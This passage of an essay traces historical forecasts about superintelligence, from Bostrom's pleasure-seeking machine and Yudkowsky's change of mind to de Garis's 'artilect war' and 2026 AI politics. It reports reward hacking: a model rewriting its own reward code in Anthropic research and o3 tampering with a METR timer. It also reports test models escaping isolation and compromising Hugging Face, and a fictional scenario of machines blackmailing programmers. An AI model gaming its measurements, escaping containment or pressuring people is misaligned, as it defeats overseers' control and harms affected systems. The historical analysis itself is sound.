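Companies already have to make such choices. Anthropic began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised not to delete the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models. Good had asked in 1965 whether owners should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete, and this promise is a partial answer to his question for much less capable systems.

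Anthropic said it did not know whether its models had any moral status, but it acted on the possibility that they did. The steps it took required few resources, and it went on training models, selling access to them and replacing them with newer ones. So far, a belief that machines might be conscious has changed how one company treats its products, but not whether it builds them. Bostrom's argument concerned a much larger choice, the replacement of humanity, so Anthropic's case is only a weak test of it.

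Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, drew the opposite lesson in August 2025. He argued that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because many people would believe the illusion and campaign for the systems' rights. Legislators have also begun to take sides. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids the state to recognise an AI system as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems non-sentient.

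These laws look much like the political attitudes that Putnam expected, though legislators may also have had more ordinary reasons, such as making sure that a human or a company pays when an AI system does harm. Putnam got the order of events wrong. He expected robots to claim that they were conscious and people to respond, but people started the debate when hardly any of them believed that the machines of the time were conscious.

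### A machine that can reach its own pleasure

Bostrom next considered a machine with complete knowledge of itself and complete power to change itself, which he called "autopotent". Suppose its makers want it to solve a physics problem and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds. If pleasure is all it ultimately wants, it will not work on the problem, because that would be wasted effort. It can put itself straight into the state it would have been in after succeeding, make the pleasure as intense as possible, and keep it going indefinitely.

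Bostrom's solution was to give the machine an ultimate goal outside itself. A machine whose goal is to solve the physics problem can also consider rewiring itself, but it judges that option by its current goal, and rewiring would leave the problem unsolved. For the same reason, a mother who wants her children to be safe will refuse a pill that only makes her believe they are safe. Bostrom thought pleasure could still be part of the machine's motivation if the machine also valued leaving that motivation unchanged.

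He used this reasoning against people who expected superintelligent machines to be spiritual beings, devoted to art and ideas for their own sake. A machine that could attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to a useful one. He saw no reason to expect it to pursue art unless its makers had built it to love art. He offered this only as a warning against attributing human psychology to machines, since he could think of possible replies.

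The argument depends on Bostrom's bracketed condition that the machine is convinced its supervisors will not interfere. If it expects them to switch the pleasure off, it has a reason to stop them, so a pleasure-seeking machine could be dangerous to people even if it had no interest in anything they cared about. The solution is also difficult because a machine needs some means of telling whether it has reached the outside goal, such as a sensor, a test or someone's report. If its makers define the goal by that evidence, the machine may pursue the evidence instead of what they wanted, which is Wiener's problem of putting in the wrong purpose.

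AI developers use something like Bostrom's reward. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that it makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more often. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic came close to testing Bostrom's case. They first rewarded a model for gaming easier tasks, for instance by flattering users or altering a checklist of its own work. Then they gave it a task where it had access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code in well under 1 per cent of attempts, although nobody had trained it to do that.

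Bostrom's machine would have taken the shortcut every time. The difference is probably because he was describing an agent that wants reward, whereas training with rewards gives a model certain habits, which need not include wanting reward. The model in this experiment also lacked complete self-knowledge. The result shows that a system can discover the shortcut without being taught it, but gives little evidence of how often a more capable system would take it.

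The case of o3, the OpenAI model that tampered with a timer in 2025 when METR asked it to speed up a program, is more relevant to Bostrom's solution. A faster program is a goal in the outside world, as he recommended. But developers can reward a model only for what they measure, and o3 changed the measurement. METR was testing a finished model, so o3 was not receiving any reward at the time. Bostrom had treated designers as able to simply choose between inner pleasure and an outside goal. With current methods, designers choose the score and find out afterwards what goal, if any, the system has learned from it.

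### Desires about desires

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Philosophers call the first a first-order desire and the second a second-order desire. People usually fail to satisfy the second because they have little control over their cravings. Bostrom reasoned that drugs and other technologies would change this. Once people can choose what to want, their second-order desires will determine their first-order ones, and as people gain power over the world, those first-order desires will determine more of what happens. He concluded that long-range forecasters should study physical limits and the higher-order desires of whoever holds the most power when these technologies arrive.

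The new weight-loss drugs are a small test of Bostrom's forecast. They reduce appetite, and millions of people who wished they wanted less food have taken them. But many users stop within a year because of the price or the side effects, so even a strong second-order desire isn't always enough. The drugs also change only one appetite, while Bostrom's forecast depends on people having settled views about which desires they would want to have in every part of their lives. Most people have never had a practical reason to form such views.

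Bostrom thought that if only a few basic values had powerful supporters, there might be only a few places where a civilisation could end up. He listed some candidates "out of the hat", including the greatest possible pleasure, the average of people's present wishes about their own desires, the most intense religious experience, and the greatest possible reproduction. He didn't count golf as a basic value, because a golfer who played only for fun would give it up for a device that produced more fun directly. But golfers who want to have really played a good round, and not just to feel as if they had, would not make that trade.

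### Whether civilisations converge

The idea that all advanced civilisations might become alike came from a puzzle about aliens. Bostrom cited an estimate of about 10 billion habitable planets in our galaxy. A single civilisation could settle the galaxy by launching one probe that copies itself, and we see no sign that anyone has. If many civilisations had been able to do this, every one of them, and every nation and faction within them, would have had to decide against it, which would not happen if their opinions differed in the ordinary way.

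Bostrom suggested that superintelligent machines might explain why civilizations would all choose not to spread through space. If there were a sound reason not to, every such machine might find it and then either persuade its government or take over. He called this strong convergence and thought it less implausible than it first seems, though he considered it more likely that intelligent life hardly ever evolves.

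He admitted that the bare claim that civilisations converge is too vague to test, and he tried to sharpen it. A forecaster has to specify which civilisations count, how long the process takes and how similar the results must be. There might also be several end points. He imagined that one of two religions, A or B, always arises in civilisations like ours, and that whichever one appears uses drugs and implants to win and keep converts. These methods work better as the religion grows more powerful, and it ends up ruling the Earth and filling space with monuments to its god. An observer could then predict that one of two futures would happen, but not which.

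Convergence is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's argument about pleasure, which held that a stable machine needs a goal from outside and will refuse changes that would defeat this goal. If so, machines with different makers may keep different goals however intelligent they become. They could still agree about facts, and about dangers that would threaten any goal, such as probes that mutate and return to attack their home planet, but they would have no reason to agree about what is worth doing. Predicting a single future therefore requires assuming either that intelligence leads to the right values or that machines with one set of values defeat all the others.

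### When philosophers disagree

Philosophers have argued about consciousness and personal identity for centuries without reaching agreement, and one might object that no prediction can follow from premises that experts dispute. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards accepting that some future AI systems will be conscious. About 27 per cent thought that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy, and about 54 per cent thought the person would die.

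Bostrom anticipated a general form of the objection, that we cannot know anything about these matters. He wrote that this claim "is a philosophical proposition too, and it would need to be argued for". He added that people will base important decisions on guesses about these questions whether they admit it or not, so anyone who thinks we should not reason about the guesses has to say how else to make them. He also suggested setting aside disputes about values by making conditional statements of the form "if you want A, the most efficient action is X".

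These replies work against a critic who says that nothing can be known. A more moderate critic can say that some answers could be known but philosophers do not know them yet, and the survey supports that. If so, Bostrom's argument about consciousness fails in its original form, because it relied on informed opinion settling on one answer. But if experts remain divided, a forecaster should still expect that some people will want to upload themselves, that others will call it suicide, and that the law will differ from place to place. This forecast is less precise than Bostrom hoped. His argument about pleasure is unaffected, since it concerns how a certain kind of agent would behave and would work equally well with "a high score" in place of "pleasure", so it requires no theory of consciousness.

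Good had suggested a more radical response to the disagreement, which he thought could not be ruled out. People could build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve the philosophical problems. In a 1982 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he observed that these problems were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, and asked whether people must solve them before they can design an ethical machine.

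Leaving philosophical questions to the machine saves a great deal of work if it is willing to answer honestly and if people can recognise a good answer. Good had already set the first condition in 1965, when he required the machine to be docile. The second is hard to meet because no experiment can show that a philosophical answer is wrong. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) accepted half of Good's idea, arguing that a superintelligence could easily do ethics better than people as far as ethics is a matter of thinking. But a machine that knows what is right does not necessarily do it, and Bostrom left it to the designers to make sure that it does.

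### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky initially assumed that a machine that knew what was right would do it. His case shows how a single philosophical premise can shape a plan, because he wrote down his reasoning while he still believed it.

In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a mailing-list post he wrote at seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) used the way goals depend on other goals to predict how superintelligent machines would behave. You cross a room to get a tissue, for example, so that you can blow your nose and stop an itch. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would question every goal in such a chain until it reached one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Since this goal would not depend on who was looking for it, it would apply to every mind, and superintelligent machines, which he called Powers, would discover it and act on it. He opposed giving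 them built-in rules like Asimov's Laws of Robotics because the rules might get in the way. He was confident that the Powers would be ethical and that they "won't knock us off".

Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He still wanted them to exist, and wrote that his dedication to the project would hardly change if the probabilities of the various outcomes, including human extinction, moved anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

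A little arithmetic explains how he could be so calm. Let *p* be the chance that life has an objective meaning, and let *V* be the value of having a superintelligence that finds it and acts on it. If life has no meaning, he thought, nothing matters, so whatever happens is worth 0. The expected value of building the machine is then

$$pV + (1-p)\times 0 = pV,$$

which is positive for any *p* above zero. Nobody needs to know how large *p* is, and nobody has a good reason to object.

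In 2000 he noticed a problem with the zero. As Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* tells it, he wondered whether some people might prefer a machine not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be particularly right to respect their preferences. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project now, and one of them might be Brian Atkins, who was paying for his institute. If *L* stands for what people would lose by their own standards, the expected value becomes

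$$pV - (1-p)L.$$

When *V* and *L* are equally large, this is positive only if *p* is above one half, so the result now depends on the probability he had been able to ignore.

He regarded this as a small gap in an otherwise perfect argument, and set out to fill it by designing a fallback morality for the machine to use if pure logic gave it no goals. That required asking how anyone would write a morality into a computer program, and his earlier theory didn't help. He later identified his original mistake as treating "an argument that would compel any mind" and "what is right" as the same thing without examining that assumption. When someone had asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he had taken the question for mere denial.

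In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he did not fully change his plans until late 2002, when he realised that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to build anything. He had believed that a superintelligence would be good by nature, so delaying it would let people die and gain nothing. Once he gave up that premise, the same forecast of enormous power became a reason to wait until somebody knew how to give a machine the right goal. Bostrom later called the opposite premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

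In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked which goal that should be. He proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. Bostrom had used desires about desires to make a forecast in 1997, and Yudkowsky used them to define what the designer should aim for. His proposal also keeps part of Good's idea, since the machine does much of the moral thinking, but people first have to decide what question to give it and make sure that it acts on the answer.

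Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the new order of work in a comment on the 2008 essay. He thought that anyone who tried to make a machine safe without a concrete design would probably miss something important, and would take longer than others took to build the first powerful machine. Yudkowsky replied that making the machine do the right thing was the whole design problem, with unstable solutions ruled out, and not a separate part to add later. He added that competition did not make the problem easier. Legg's prediction about the order of events has held up so far, since companies have built very capable systems before anyone has found a reliable way to choose their goals. This does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, because he thought that building the first powerful machine was no use if it had the wrong goal.

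## Predicting an ideological split over building superintelligence

Hilary Putnam expected quarrels about robots to harden into political attitudes, though he did not describe the sides. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) had already depicted two parties fighting a civil war over machines.

The novel's narrator, a traveller, finds a country with hardly any machinery. Some five hundred years earlier, a scholar there published a book arguing that machines would in time rule people. He feared "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", though he feared none of the machines of his own day. He wanted people to destroy the most advanced machines while they still could, and asked them to destroy every invention of the previous 300 years. People argued for several years about a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, and finally ruled that it was dangerous.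 All parties agreed on a limit of 271 years, which was just long enough to include it.

The destruction caused misery across the country, and civil war followed. Machinists and anti-machinists fought for many years, and the narrator hears that the war halved the population. The anti-machinists won, using new weapons. Their advisers, the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, had insisted that they use every known improvement in the art of war until the fighting was over.

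Butler was joking, so it would be unfair to judge the story as a forecast. But the scholar has to answer people who think there will never be a clash, because the change will come too slowly to shock anyone and most people will accept any arrangement that brings cheaper food and clothing. He has no real argument against them. The idea of machines replacing his descendants horrifies him, and he trusts that it will horrify everyone else. In the novel it does, but anyone who seriously predicts such a war has to explain why people would react that way.

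### De Garis's estimate of the machine

Hugo de Garis began predicting an actual war over superintelligence in the 1990s, while he was trying to build artificial brains in Japan. Finney (1997), in the mailing-list post *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis told *Wired* that the supporters of superintelligent machines would flee into space and their opponents would pursue them. Den Otter (1999), in *Artilects & stuff*, quoted him calling a war that killed billions "almost inevitable" before 2100. De Garis gave the fullest versions of his forecast in a book manuscript (2001) and a short paper (2008), both titled *The Artilect War*.

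He began with a calculation. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about ten thousand connections to others, and each connection signals at up to about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these figures gives

$$10^{11}\times 10^{4}\times 10 = 10^{16}\ \text{bits per second.}$$

He then extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, and expected that one atom would store one bit by about 2020. A handheld object has about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms, and an atom can switch in 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds, so a handheld machine could process 10<sup>39</sup> bits a second. The 2008 paper rounds this up to 10<sup>40</sup>, a trillion trillion times the figure for the brain. A machine the size of an asteroid would reach 10<sup>52</sup>.

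An ordinary computer could not run at anything like this speed. Erasing a bit at room temperature gives off at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat, so a machine that erased 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second would give off more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a machine would explode. He relied on reversible computing, which in principle avoids this heat by calculating without erasing anything. Nobody has built a practical reversible computer, and no chip on sale in 2026 comes near one bit per atom.

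De Garis conceded that speed is not the same as intelligence. He wrote in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second but still far from intelligent. He expected brain scientists to supply what was missing once they could explore the brain with molecule-sized robots. Engineers built today's AI systems without those robots and without much knowledge of how the brain works.

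Most of these errors do not undermine de Garis's forecast of a political split, because people can fear a machine only somewhat cleverer than they are. His claim that machines would become trillions of times more intelligent than humans matters more for explaining their admirers. He thought people would come to worship these machines, and a machine that only outperforms people at some jobs would inspire little worship.

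### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Cosmists want to build artilects, de Garis's word for superintelligent machines. Human concerns look trivial to them when they compare an 80-year human life with a universe billions of years old. Most have no religion, but de Garis thought building artilects would satisfy their religious feelings, since they would believe they were building gods.

De Garis was a Cosmist at heart, and in 2001 he told a story to explain why. Visitors with godlike technology reach the Earth 3 billion years ago, when the only living things are bacteria. They alter the bacteria's DNA so that nothing with more than one cell can ever evolve, and so Einstein and Beethoven never exist. De Garis thought that was a tragedy, and that refusing to build artilects would be another, even though the rise of larger creatures "was no picnic for the bacteria".

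The story is persuasive partly because its readers are the larger creatures. It also leaves out the hardest part of the Cosmist position. Cosmists would be gambling with the lives of billions of people who never agreed to the risk and who, unlike bacteria, have plans, have wishes for their descendants, and want to go on living.

Terrans oppose artilects mainly because the machines might come to see people as we see mosquitoes, and they argue that the only way to eliminate this risk is never to build them. They add that nobody can calculate the risk. De Garis agreed that it can't be calculated because of his own work making circuits by "evolutionary engineering", which means changing them at random, testing them and keeping the ones that do best. He usually did not try to find out how the winners worked. He thought engineers would have to build artilects in the same way, so nobody could predict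 what an artilect would do by examining it. Testing one in a factory would not solve the problem, because a machine as clever as a person could be dangerous during the test.

This argument has held up better than his hardware. Engineers now train neural networks instead of evolving them, but the results are just as hard to understand.

Terrans also have a less rational motive, an instinctive fear of anything nearly human yet different. De Garis thought it mattered little politically whether this fear was justified, because if several billion people felt it, they would want its cause removed. Butler's scholar had relied on much the same feeling.

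Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some of them hope this will prevent the conflict, since no Terrans would be left to object if everyone became an artilect. De Garis called this naive, because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. By his estimate, a piece of the added material the size of a grain of sugar would have far more computing power than the brain it joined. If a mother gave her new baby such an implant, he argued, the child would spend about a trillionth of its capacity on human thoughts, and a Terran would think she had killed her baby. Cyborgs would also look like anyone else, which would make Terrans more suspicious of everybody.

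### From argument to war

In the 2008 paper, products based on artificial brains improve every year until their industry is the world's largest. As the gap between people and machines closes, voters form parties around the three positions. Debate turns into panic. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and arsonists burn robot factories. The Terrans reason that they would lose once artilects exist, so they have to act first, and that killing a few million Cosmists is better than risking billions of lives. They seize the world government that de Garis expected by the middle of the century and begin a purge. But the Cosmists, who have read the same arguments and armed themselves, strike back.

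De Garis's 2001 manuscript describes a different route, with more politics and space travel. Sooner or later a machine does something terrible, such as poisoning its owners, or a network of machines blackmails its programmers for better hardware. The public turns on the industry, and the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry resist for a time, and de Garis thought Japan might be one of them, but eventually every government adopts the Terran position. The remaining Cosmists lose their jobs and live under surveillance. A few hundred of them pose as a mining company or a religious order, set up a colony on an asteroid, and build their artilects there. They keep a weapon ready, perhaps a plague of microscopic machines, in case people on Earth find out.

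De Garis presented the later stages as speculation and invited readers to invent better ones. He thought the details hardly mattered, because any major war fought with late 21st-century weapons would kill billions of people, which he called "gigadeath".

The two routes differ in who holds power. In the 2008 version the Terrans need a coup to take over the world, while in the 2001 version they already govern every country. A conflict between all the governments on Earth and a few hundred people on an asteroid is closer to a hunt for terrorists than to a world war. It kills billions only because de Garis simply assumes the fugitives have a weapon that can destroy a planet.

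### The evidence for gigadeath

De Garis supported his predicted death toll with a graph of deaths in major wars. It shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and billions for the artilect war. The last figure is the prediction itself, so the graph has data from only three wars.

The extrapolation's arithmetic is correct. Deaths in major wars rose from 1 million in 1815 to about 75 million in 1945, or roughly 3.3 per cent a year, and continuing at that rate gives about 8 billion deaths for a war in 2085. But the slope depends on which wars are on the graph. It omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s. With that war included, the death tolls of the worst wars hardly grew between then and 1918. Even a reliable trend in the size of the worst wars would not show how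 likely the next one is or what it will be about. There has been no war on the scale of the Second World War in the 81 years since it ended.

His second piece of evidence was a comparison with the 20th century's dispute over who should own capital. He thought the question of who should be the dominant species would divide the 21st century just as bitterly. The comparison does show that an abstract question can lead to revolutions, purges and civil wars. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, even though they had thousands of nuclear weapons and reasons to strike first. The dispute over capital is therefore at least as good a precedent for a long cold war as for the war he predicted. It also concerned things that people dealt with every day, such as wages, rent and land, and the fate of the species may not move voters in the same way.

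His third piece of evidence came from votes he held at the end of his lectures on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that the machines might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent of the audience to vote yes, but between 40 and 60 per cent did. The even split made him gloomier, because he thought it would make the conflict more bitter.

People who go to a lecture about godlike machines are unlikely to be typical of the public, and they voted just after listening to a persuasive speaker who was drawn to the idea. They could answer only yes or no. De Garis also reported that most of them, like him, were highly ambivalent, which undermines his conclusion. Ambivalent people can split evenly when forced to choose, but unlike two convinced camps, they do not usually take up arms. De Garis did not rely on the even split when he described the war. In the 2001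 manuscript he guessed that, when it came to the point, most people would side with the Terrans out of fear.

### Multiplying the steps

Each stage of the forecast is plausible if the earlier ones have happened, so the whole forecast can seem nearly certain to a reader who accepts the stages one at a time. This is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters. The table divides the 2008 version into seven steps and gives each an invented 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

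| Step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| 1. Machines far cleverer than people look possible this century | 70% |
| 2. Whether to build them becomes a leading political question | 49% |
| 3. Opinion hardens into camps that refuse to compromise | 34% |
| 4. Organised groups on either side turn to violence | 24% |
| 5. The Terrans try to destroy the Cosmists | 17% |
| 6. The Cosmists are strong enough to fight back | 12% |
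| 7. The war kills billions of people | 8% |

If "almost inevitable" is read as a 90 per cent chance, each step would need to be about 98.5 per cent likely, and nobody could justify that figure for the last four.

De Garis thought many different routes led to the same war. If so, the probabilities in the middle of the table are too low, because another chain of events might replace one that breaks at step 5. But every route needs the first three steps and the last one, so even if some route from step 3 to a war were certain, the total would be only 24 per cent. That is far from inevitable, though an 8 per cent chance of billions of deaths would be enough to justify the sleepless nights he described.

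### What other researchers made of it

Several AI researchers thought the whole subject ridiculous. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) called the idea that machines would take over from people "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. The Knowledge (XXG) article *Hugo de Garis* quotes Malcolm dismissing de Garis's scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had happened to catch the media's attention.

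This objection only partly answers de Garis. The war he predicted depends on people believing that machines might take over, whether or not machines ever could. Europeans once executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, though witches did not exist. Malcolm would have been right about the war only if machines had stayed so unintelligent that nobody could keep believing in the danger.

Kevin Warwick, a British robotics researcher, called the scenario a "hellish nightmare" of the kind seen in films, but he accepted its premise. In 1997 he had argued that a takeover by machines was all but inevitable. According to the same article, de Garis asked him in 2000 which side he was on, and Warwick answered that he was against building artilects, which in effect made him a Terran. De Garis felt a shiver and remembered reading how an intellectual disagreement among Russian revolutionaries had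 ended in civil war.

A better criticism concerned the forecasters' expertise. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000), written with the committee of Britain's biggest AI society, compared Warwick with astrologers, who draw on astronomy to make predictions of their own. The committee put the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, in the same group. The criticism also applies to de Garis, who offered his work as a brain builder as a reason to trust him. Designing circuits had not taught him how political parties form or why countries go to war.

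Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew Hugo de Garis slightly, agreed that AI would divide people but doubted that this would lead to the war de Garis predicted. In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, written around 2001, he expected the argument between AI's supporters and opponents to be a huge part of public life over the next century, but a more complicated one than de Garis imagined, "mixed up with the whole mess" of more familiar conflicts. He thought another world war, if there was one, would be about religion, money and national pride.

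### The sides since 2023

De Garis kept expecting the argument to begin soon. In 2001 he predicted a vigorous debate among intellectuals before 2010. In 2012 he was advising on a Hollywood film about the issue, and *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that he believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014. It became mainstream after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This fits his account of how the debate would start better than it fits his dates. He had written that conversation machines would start out as amusing toys, and that after a string of improvements people would begin to ask how clever their makers meant to let them get.

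Opponents organised quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Activists founded the protest group PauseAI the same year. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

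On the other side, people who call themselves effective accelerationists want AI companies to move as fast as they can. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a popular version of the case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. His argument differs from Cosmism because it is about saving human lives. De Garis defined a Cosmist as someone who accepts the risk of human extinction for the sake of something greater, whereas most accelerationists think the risk is small or imaginary.

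De Garis assumed that the two camps would agree about the danger but disagree about what was worth dying for. Evidence could not settle such a dispute over values. The present dispute is largely about facts, such as how likely people are to lose control of superintelligent systems, so evidence can change people's minds. An accelerationist who came to believe that extinction was likely would probably change sides.

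Some people do hold views like those of de Garis's Cosmists. Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not resist it. An early statement of effective accelerationism, from 2022, disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to machines. But few people have expressed such views, and nobody has founded a political party on them. Cyborgs are rarer still. Neuralink, Musk's company, put its first brain implant into a person in 2024, but its early users were people with paralysis who wanted to control a computer, and they have shown no sign of sharing the Cyborgs' ambition to become godlike.

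The public is not evenly split either. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on the issue, and the wording of its questions may have favoured its position. But only a very large bias could turn an even split into these figures, so de Garis's first guess of 90 to 10 was the better guide, though he gave it up after counting hands in lecture halls.

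The survey also let people choose to wait until the machine is safe, an option that de Garis's own question left out. Someone who chooses it is neither a Terran nor a Cosmist. De Garis considered the decision binary because people either build artilects or do not, and he thought nobody could ever show that artilects were safe. If he was right about safety, waiting for proof amounts to deciding never to build them. But the people who choose to wait do not see it that way, and their beliefs determine which side they join.

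### A ban before Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in line with the Terrans' position. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and imprison offenders for up to 20 years. A company that broke the ban could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced and permanent closure. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

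The reasons for the bill resemble de Garis's 2001 story, in which politicians ban the technology after a machine misbehaves. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office pointed to recent incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems. De Garis had doubted that the first serious incident would happen in people's homes, since companies would test household products thoroughly. He was right about that, and the incidents support the Terran argument that a test can itself be dangerous. But he had imagined incidents on the scale of mass unemployment or soldier robots running amok, whereas these were break-ins to computer systems.

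Like the Erewhonians arguing over the mangle, the bill's sponsors have had trouble defining which machines to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines the forbidden machine as one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only machines that exceed it across most domains. Under the first wording the bill would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that it covered systems already on sale. Both versions add any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which is closer to what worries people but much harder to test for. De Garis had written of a "safe" limit on machine intelligence without saying how anyone would measure it.

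The political split over the bill looks little like de Garis's three parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, but the issue has cut across the usual political alliances. Sanders, a socialist, attended a conference on AI legislation at which Bannon also appeared. Some people who build AI support the ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. De Garis had expected some brain builders to raise the alarm, as he did, but he also expected the industry's leaders to be the Terrans' chief enemies. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight, and Trump was resisting it. Their companies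 kept building, and they may not welcome much regulation in practice, but their requests for oversight don't fit the role de Garis predicted for them.

De Garis's prediction about the United States and China has held up better. He predicted that neither country's defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead, and the Los Angeles Times describes the fear that China would carry on alone as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump plans to create an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. De Garis concluded from this kind of rivalry that Cosmism would become the entrenched philosophy of defence departments. But a general can want a machine because the enemy might get one first, and an investor can want one for the profits, without either having any opinion about the destiny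 of the universe. De Garis counted both military rivalry and profit among the Cosmists' arguments, and so treated people whose interest in the machines is mostly practical as believers in Cosmism.

He paid less attention to the everyday grievances people now raise in the argument. He expected robots to free people from boring work, and wrote little about those who might lose their wages as a result. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in 2024, 64 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The Los Angeles Times cites another poll in which 53 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, partly because of the data centres that companies are building near people's homes. People also still disagree about who should own capital. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill to tax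 the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds into a public fund. Goertzel predicted a mess of familiar conflicts, which describes all this better than de Garis's prediction that one new conflict would replace the old ones.

### Violence and first strikes

De Garis expected violence to start on the fringe, with attacks on companies and their executives. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to a man who had been active in Stop AI, a protest group. In April 2026, according to prosecutors, a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Both fit the earliest part of de Garis's fourth stage, but the step in the table requires organised groups, and the main organisations that campaign for a pause reject violence.

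The Terrans' reason for striking first has had more influence on people who think about governments. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international agreement to shut down large AI training runs, and argued that countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope this threat will deter everyone from trying, as the threat of retaliation has deterred nuclear attacks.

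De Garis described the same closing window, in which it is safer to act before the machine exists than after, but his attackers have different motives. His Terrans want nobody to have an artilect, whereas a government in this position mainly objects to its rival having one and may be building its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect the sabotage to target machines and power supplies, while de Garis's Terrans set out to kill the builders. Sabotage could still start a war, but it would be between states that both want superintelligence, whereas de Garis predicted a war between people who want it and people who do not.

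## Choosing which questions to work on, and how early

Hugo de Garis thought that one question, whether to build artilects, would dominate the politics of this century. Most other early futurists worked on several questions at once and rarely explained why they had picked them.

Three texts come close to setting out an agenda. In his 1970 paper, Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and discussed the ultraintelligent machine along with many ordinary applications. Trappl asked AI researchers what their field would do to society and collected their views in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (1986). In 1997 Bostrom listed 22 questions for "the philosophy of superintelligence", a subject he hoped others would found.

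### What the early writers put first

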